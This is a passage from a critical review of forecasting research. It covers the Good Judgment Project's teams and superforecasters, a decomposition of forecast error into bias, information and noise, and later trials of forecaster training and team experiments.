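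The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's report on the study, *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, says that team polls produced the most accurate predictions when combined with an algorithm, which puts them ahead of both the independent polls and the market. The elite teams of superforecasters cannot explain this result, because the analysis excluded them, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

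In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) quotes Tetlock as reporting that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, but that ordinary teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. If the crowd here means the combined forecast of people outside teams, averaging their forecasts removes more than half of the teams' advantage, as one would expect if independent forecasters' errors vary more than teammates' errors do and so cancel out more.

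Tetlock also reported that prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, which seems to contradict the 2017 study. His figures may refer to simple averages of the teams' forecasts, which were less accurate than the market in that study too. An organization that set up teams and only averaged their forecasts might do worse than one that ran a market.

### The elite teams

The project called the 60 members of its five elite teams superforecasters. On questions open for at least a month, their Brier scores (lower is more accurate) averaged 0.25 in the first week, 0.19 in the middle two weeks and 0.07 in the last. Ordinary teams with probability training averaged 0.40, 0.28 and 0.16 over the same periods.

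Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, a summary of the research, adds that they were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions.

The project chose its 60 superforecasters for their accuracy, so they would probably have done well anywhere. It then gave all of them able teammates, training and a flattering title at the same time. If it had randomly assigned half of them to carry on as before, comparing the two halves would have shown how much these changes together helped.

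The superforecasters' continued success does not settle the matter either. Some of the top scorers in any year have been lucky, so their scores should fall back toward the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues found no such fall in Year 2 and inferred that forecasting is at least partly a skill. Yet Kokotajlo gives the correlation between one year's performance and the next as 0.65, so a forecaster two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be only about 1.3 better the next. He also reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. If the superforecasters' scores did not fall, working in elite teams may have made up for the luck they lost.

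*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". It attributes their accuracy to ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation and a richer environment. The name "superforecaster" doesn't imply a separate kind of person. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that 2% of forecasters will always be in the top 2%, and that the project chose the cutoff.

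### Comparing those who just qualified with those who just missed

Horowitz and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to try to separate the effect of joining an elite team from the effect of selection. This method uses a cutoff as a substitute for random assignment. People just above and just below the cutoff should be almost equally skilled, since a little luck could have put either on the other side. If those just above it do much better the next year, the invitation to an elite team is a likely reason.

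To be invited, forecasters had to score in the top 2% of their condition and forecast on at least 45 questions. The researchers determined who qualified using Year 1 scores that included filled-in averages for skipped questions. For Year 2, they used standardized scores on the questions people answered. They estimated the jump in Year 2 accuracy at the cutoff, allowing for the tendency of better Year 1 forecasters to do better in Year 2.

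The jump was 0.265 on the standardized scale (standard error 0.035; 95% confidence interval about 0.20 to 0.33). This is a large effect, since individuals' average scores in the 2015 sample had a standard deviation of 0.29. The estimate compares people who were invited with people who were not, regardless of who accepted. This keeps the extra motivation of those who accepted from being counted as an effect of teams, but it probably understates the benefit to people who joined.

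Horowitz and colleagues take the result as evidence that teamwork itself has an effect, but some of the people who just missed out were in ordinary teams rather than working alone. The estimate therefore measures the effect of being invited to an elite team, which brought strong teammates, a title and, for people who had not already had it, training. It cannot show how much of the gain came from discussion, or whether average forecasters would gain as much from a team of average forecasters.

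The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well, because the invited people were placed in only five teams and the standard error does not appear to account for this. The analysis included only people who answered at least 30 questions in Year 2. If the invitation affected who reached that number, the groups on either side of the invitation cutoff became less comparable.

### What the better teams wrote

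Horowitz and colleagues analyzed the explanations that forecasters posted with their predictions. Members of elite teams wrote longer first explanations than members of ordinary teams and came back to add more. They also shared the work more evenly. On a typical question, the most active member of an elite team posted about four times as often as the team's average member. In ordinary teams, the most active member posted at least eight times as often as the average member on about half of the questions.

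Teams in which a larger share of members commented were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for whether a team was untrained, trained or elite. The benefit leveled off once about 40% of members commented. This suggests that a team does better with several active members than with one, but the pattern may instead arise because good forecasters have more to contribute.

The researchers analyzed what people wrote with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They set it to find 45 topics and looked closely at three. One contained words about teammates, such as "thank", "team" and "follow". Another concerned sharing information, and the third contained words about probability, such as "chance", "estimate" and "distribution". One explanation that used many probability words came from a forecaster who estimated, using a random-walk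 model, a 14% chance that a price would reach 105. The forecaster compared this with the roughly 10% implied by option prices and asked teammates to criticize the calculation.

In 8,662 explanations from elite teams, those that combined talk of teammates with analysis were associated with better forecasts, but neither element was on its own. According to the model's coefficients, a forecast whose explanation was 20% teammate talk and 20% information-sharing would be about 0.10 better on the standardized scale than one whose explanation had neither. With probability language in place of information-sharing, the improvement would be about 0.05.

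The evidence for these combinations is thin. The one with information-sharing was significant at the 5% level, but the one with probability language was significant only at the 10% level. Neither pattern appeared in ordinary teams. Because there were 45 topics to choose from, a few associations this strong could arise by chance. The regression therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's statement that teams which reasoned more explicitly about probability "also excelled".

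## Re-analyses and later trials: why the methods might work and whether the gains recur

### Separating bias, information and noise

Trained people and team members might have earned better Brier scores because they stopped erring in one direction, learned more about the events, or became less erratic. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate them and applied it to the project's data. Mellers and Tetlock are among the paper's four authors, so this is not an outside check.

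The paper introduces the model with a game in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees only the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The second forecaster's answers vary from round to round, but this variation reflects information because it is correlated with the outcome.

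Bias is systematic error. Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before seeing a toss, this person puts the chance of two heads at 36%. After seeing the first toss, the person says 0% or 60%, which averages 30% instead of 25%.

Noise comes from reacting to something irrelevant. Suppose the researcher shows a forecaster two tosses, only one of which belongs to the game, and the forecaster thinks both do. The forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The forecasts still average 25%, so there is no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625. This covariance is the forecaster's information, and it is the same amount that the person who saw the first toss had. The remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

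Noise can reduce accuracy more than a lack of information does. On the project's scale, someone who sees the first toss and interprets it correctly has an average Brier score of 0.25, and someone who always says 25% averages 0.375. The noisy forecaster knows more than the person who always says 25% but does worse, averaging 0.50.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden variable, Z\*, that adds up every signal relevant to the outcome, including signals that have not yet appeared. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A second variable, Z₀, represents the forecaster's reading of the signals. Both follow a bell curve, and Z\* has a variance of 1. The three parameters are:

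- Bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z\*], the average amount by which the forecaster's reading is too high or too low.
- Information = Cov(Z₀, Z\*), which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to predict perfectly).
- Noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z\*), the variation in the reading that has nothing to do with the outcome.

The forecaster then reports the probability Φ(Z₀ / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

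This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about these errors, they would correct for them, and their forecasts would look just like those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information. No amount of data could then separate the three components. Satopää and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the Brier score rewards forecasters for removing any error they know about.

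### Why a course on bias mainly reduced noise

The analysis covers two-outcome questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. The researchers recoded each question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Bias therefore means overestimating or underestimating the chance of change.

The table gives each component's contribution to the improvement in Brier scores 30 days before a question resolved, as a percentage of the comparison group's score. A component's contribution depends on the order in which the three change, because extra information helps little while heavy noise hides it. The researchers therefore averaged each contribution over all six possible orders.

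| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams against individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams against individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Among people working alone, nearly nine tenths of the benefit of training came from less noise. The training told them to start from base rates, but their bias hardly changed, from 0.46 without training to 0.45 with it. Someone with that much bias but no information or noise would put the chance of change at about 33%, when change actually happened about 19% of the time.

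The project had designed the course to remove biases, and its earlier papers attributed the gains to their removal. Satopää and colleagues suggest that starting from a base rate makes forecasts more stable. They also suggest that the course may have taught people to distinguish between high probabilities such as 90% and 95%, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 19 to 1. They acknowledge that they offer these explanations in hindsight.

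The surprise comes partly from how the model defines bias and noise. It counts overconfidence as noise, because random errors push forecasts too close to 0% and 100%. Moore and colleagues had found that training halved overconfidence, which this model would register as less noise. The model also gives each group a single bias parameter, so if one member always guesses too high and another always too low, their errors count as noise too. Training may therefore have corrected several errors that psychologists call biases without changing the model's bias parameter.

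It is also hard to tell steadier judgment from simple caution. A rough calculation from the model's estimates suggests that if the untrained forecasters had moved every forecast about 12% of the way toward their group's average, measured on the model's scale, their noise would have fallen about as much as training reduced it. Their information would have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.31. The estimate for trained people was 0.34, but the margin of error on the difference was about 0.03, so the model can barely rule out caution as the explanation. The improvement in resolution that Mellers and colleagues found is better evidence against it, because caution alone would not improve resolution.

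Teams improved on all three components. Among trained forecasters, teamwork reduced bias more when the deadline was distant and added more information as the deadline approached. This fits the Year 1 scores, in which the teams' lead widened toward the end of a question.

Lower noise also accounted for about half of the elite teams' advantage over trained teams. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their accuracy more to discipline than to unusually perceptive readings of the news. But because of how the project selected superforecasters, the comparison cannot show how much of their lower noise came from working in an elite team.

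The model treats any variation it cannot link to the outcome as noise, which could include systematic errors it fails to identify. As a check, the researchers ran a pilot experiment in which people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Some participants saw more rounds of play, some saw records with random errors, and some saw records with errors that only turned cooperation into defection. The model correctly detected each change.

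### Newcomers: different explanations, similar accuracy

A more recent re-analysis raises doubts about whether training improved everyone's accuracy. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to rate forecasters' written explanations from 0 to 2 on each of 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or relying on gut feeling. In an appendix, they compared newcomers in Years 2 to 4 whom the project had randomly assigned to probability training (214 people) or no training (199).

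Looking only at newcomers avoids the effects of earlier scenario training and dropout between seasons, which complicate the results for returning forecasters. But the Year 3 newcomers may have included people from rival groups in the tournament.

Training clearly changed what people wrote. Trained newcomers' explanations averaged 42.5 words, compared with 29.0 for untrained newcomers. Longer texts give a scorer more chances to find any pattern, so the researchers adjusted for length. Of the 50 patterns common enough to analyze, five were still reliably more frequent after training:

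- statistical reasoning
- a blend of statistical and causal reasoning
- forecasting "best practices"
- use of easily accessible news or data
- reliance on facts

The same five stood out without the adjustment, which matters because training itself affected length.

Over all three years, however, the two groups were nearly identical in accuracy, scoring −0.12 and −0.13 on a standardized measure where higher is better (d = 0.01, p = .89). Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. In Year 2 the trained newcomers scored better, at −0.07 against −0.46, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (d = 0.34, p = .15). The differences in Years 3 and 4 were small.

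Chang and colleagues had also compared trained and untrained newcomers separately from veterans. The trained newcomers were 10%, 3% and 7% more accurate in Years 2, 3 and 4, although none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. If training had no effect, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing gains in all three years.

| | Chang and colleagues | Karvetski and colleagues |
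|---|---|---|
| Minimum activity | More than 30 questions attempted | Not stated for this comparison |
| Written explanations | Not required | Required |
| Days before a person's first forecast | Left out of the score | Filled in with the median score |
| Newcomers' gain from training | 10%, 3% and 7% | None overall |

On average, Chang and colleagues' newcomers gained almost as much as their full samples did in the same years, so being new does not explain the discrepancy.

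A more likely explanation is that the later analysis included less active people. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvetski and colleagues usually require explanations on at least ten questions, but the Year 2 figures suggest that they did not apply this minimum to the newcomers. A gap of 0.39 that equals 0.34 standard deviations implies a standard deviation of about 1.15, compared with about 0.3 in the paper's main sample, which did meet the minimum. Averages vary this widely when many people have answered only a few questions.

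If so, the comparison is weaker evidence than its p-value of .89 suggests. With 413 people, the margin of error on d is about 0.19 either way. If the standard deviation was 1.15 in all three years, that margin is about 0.22 on the standardized scale, and the comparison could have missed a true gain as large as those Chang and colleagues found in their full samples (0.07 to 0.15). If the standard deviation was nearer 0.3, the margin is only about 0.06, and the two papers conflict.

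The results also have two possible interpretations. Training may help only people who keep forecasting, because they get to practice what they learned. Or training may help hardly anyone, and the gain in the earlier paper may come partly from its activity filter, which removed more trained than untrained people in some years. The requirement to write explanations could distort the later comparison in a similar way, since training may affect who writes them. Filling in median scores for the days before a first forecast would also shrink any real difference between the groups. Scoring everyone the project assigned, however little they did afterwards, would help distinguish these possibilities.

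The changes in the explanations do not settle the question, because people can learn the vocabulary of good forecasting without forecasting better. In Year 4, the project showed selected explanations from its main platform to forecasters on a parallel one. They rated each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5 according to how well it applied CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 5,190 of these explanations and found that the average rating had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of the accompanying forecast, but .62 with the square root of the word count. The ratings were better at identifying good forecasters, with a correlation of .40 among 141 people who had at least ten rated explanations.

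### A training trial with an active control group

In the project's trials, untrained volunteers received nothing in place of the course. IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested combinations of human judgment and automated statistical forecasts, included a trial with a better control group. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that one team entered between April and November 2019. Its 547 participants were quite unlike the Good Judgment Project's volunteers because they came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned $20 for each week in which they made at least five forecasts, and could also win prizes for accuracy.

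During their second active week, participants either took a training course of about 30 minutes or read popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips on accuracy. The course, presented as a cartoon story, combined probabilistic reasoning with advice on how far to trust a statistical model's forecast. Trained participants were then more accurate than the control group (d = 0.56). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained person would beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 65% of the time, much as in Year 2 of the Good Judgment Project. The researchers also compared the groups' accuracy before the course to check that the trained group had not been better from the start.

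The control group also had something to read, so the trained group's advantage is unlikely to come from extra attention, a reminder to take the task seriously or exposure to the subject of forecasting. A cartoon may be more motivating than an article, though. The trial also cannot show which lessons mattered, and some of them concerned statistical models that the original course had not needed to cover.

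People who saw an animated version of the course were more accurate than those who saw a static one (p < .001). The test statistic implies a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, well over half the size of the overall training effect. The animated group also made slightly more forecasts per question and attempted about 5% more questions, so the animation may have worked partly by keeping people interested.

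The published account of the trial is only a paragraph long and omits the size of the control group and any margin of error for the main result. For details, Benjamin and colleagues refer to a conference paper by Regina Joseph and Pavel Atanasov, *Predictive training and accuracy*, but they date it to January 2019, three months before the trial began. Either the date is wrong or that paper describes something else, perhaps the competition's earlier trial. The result is encouraging, but it deserves less weight than one from a fully reported experiment.

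### Later experiments on teams

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 Team Dynamics experiment could provide a more direct test of teamwork. Barker and colleagues designed it to measure how group size and information sharing affect accuracy. Participants first forecast alone and explained their reasoning. Later they rated how much other people's explanations helped them update their own forecasts. They estimated quantities rather than the probabilities of events, giving a middle value and a range around it for each quantity.

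Karvetski and colleagues report that the first of these steps alone produced 61,796 explanations from 3,143 people on 24 questions, which they used to test their scoring method. The forecasts in that step came before any teamwork, so they provide no evidence on whether teams help. As of June 2026, Barker and colleagues had published only the experiment's preregistration, a plan filed in advance, not its accuracy results.

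Team size may affect how much people contribute. A dissertation, *The Analysis of Activity and Accuracy in Group-Based Forecasting*, used data from a four-year geopolitical tournament that randomly assigned people to teams of five or 15. It found that the smaller teams were more active.

In another experiment, reported in *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan asked volunteers to forecast eight events from 2018, such as whether a NATO member would invoke the alliance's mutual defense clause. They measured 29 traits, including demographics and personality, and randomly assigned half the participants to work with people either similar or dissimilar to them. Groups had about five or about 25 members.

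Participants forecast alone, searched the web under time pressure, forecast again, and then discussed the question. Searching did not improve their forecasts. Estimated Brier scores fell from 0.22 at the start to 0.15 for private forecasts and 0.12 for the group's agreed forecast after the discussion. There was no control group without a discussion, so some of the improvement could reflect extra time to think.

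Diversity helped large groups more than small ones. When the researchers combined the forecasts, several separate small groups did better than one large group, as expected if separate groups' errors are less correlated. But there was only one large group at each level of diversity, and seven of the eight forecast events did not happen. For the combined forecasts, neither the benefit of diversity nor its interaction with group size remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.
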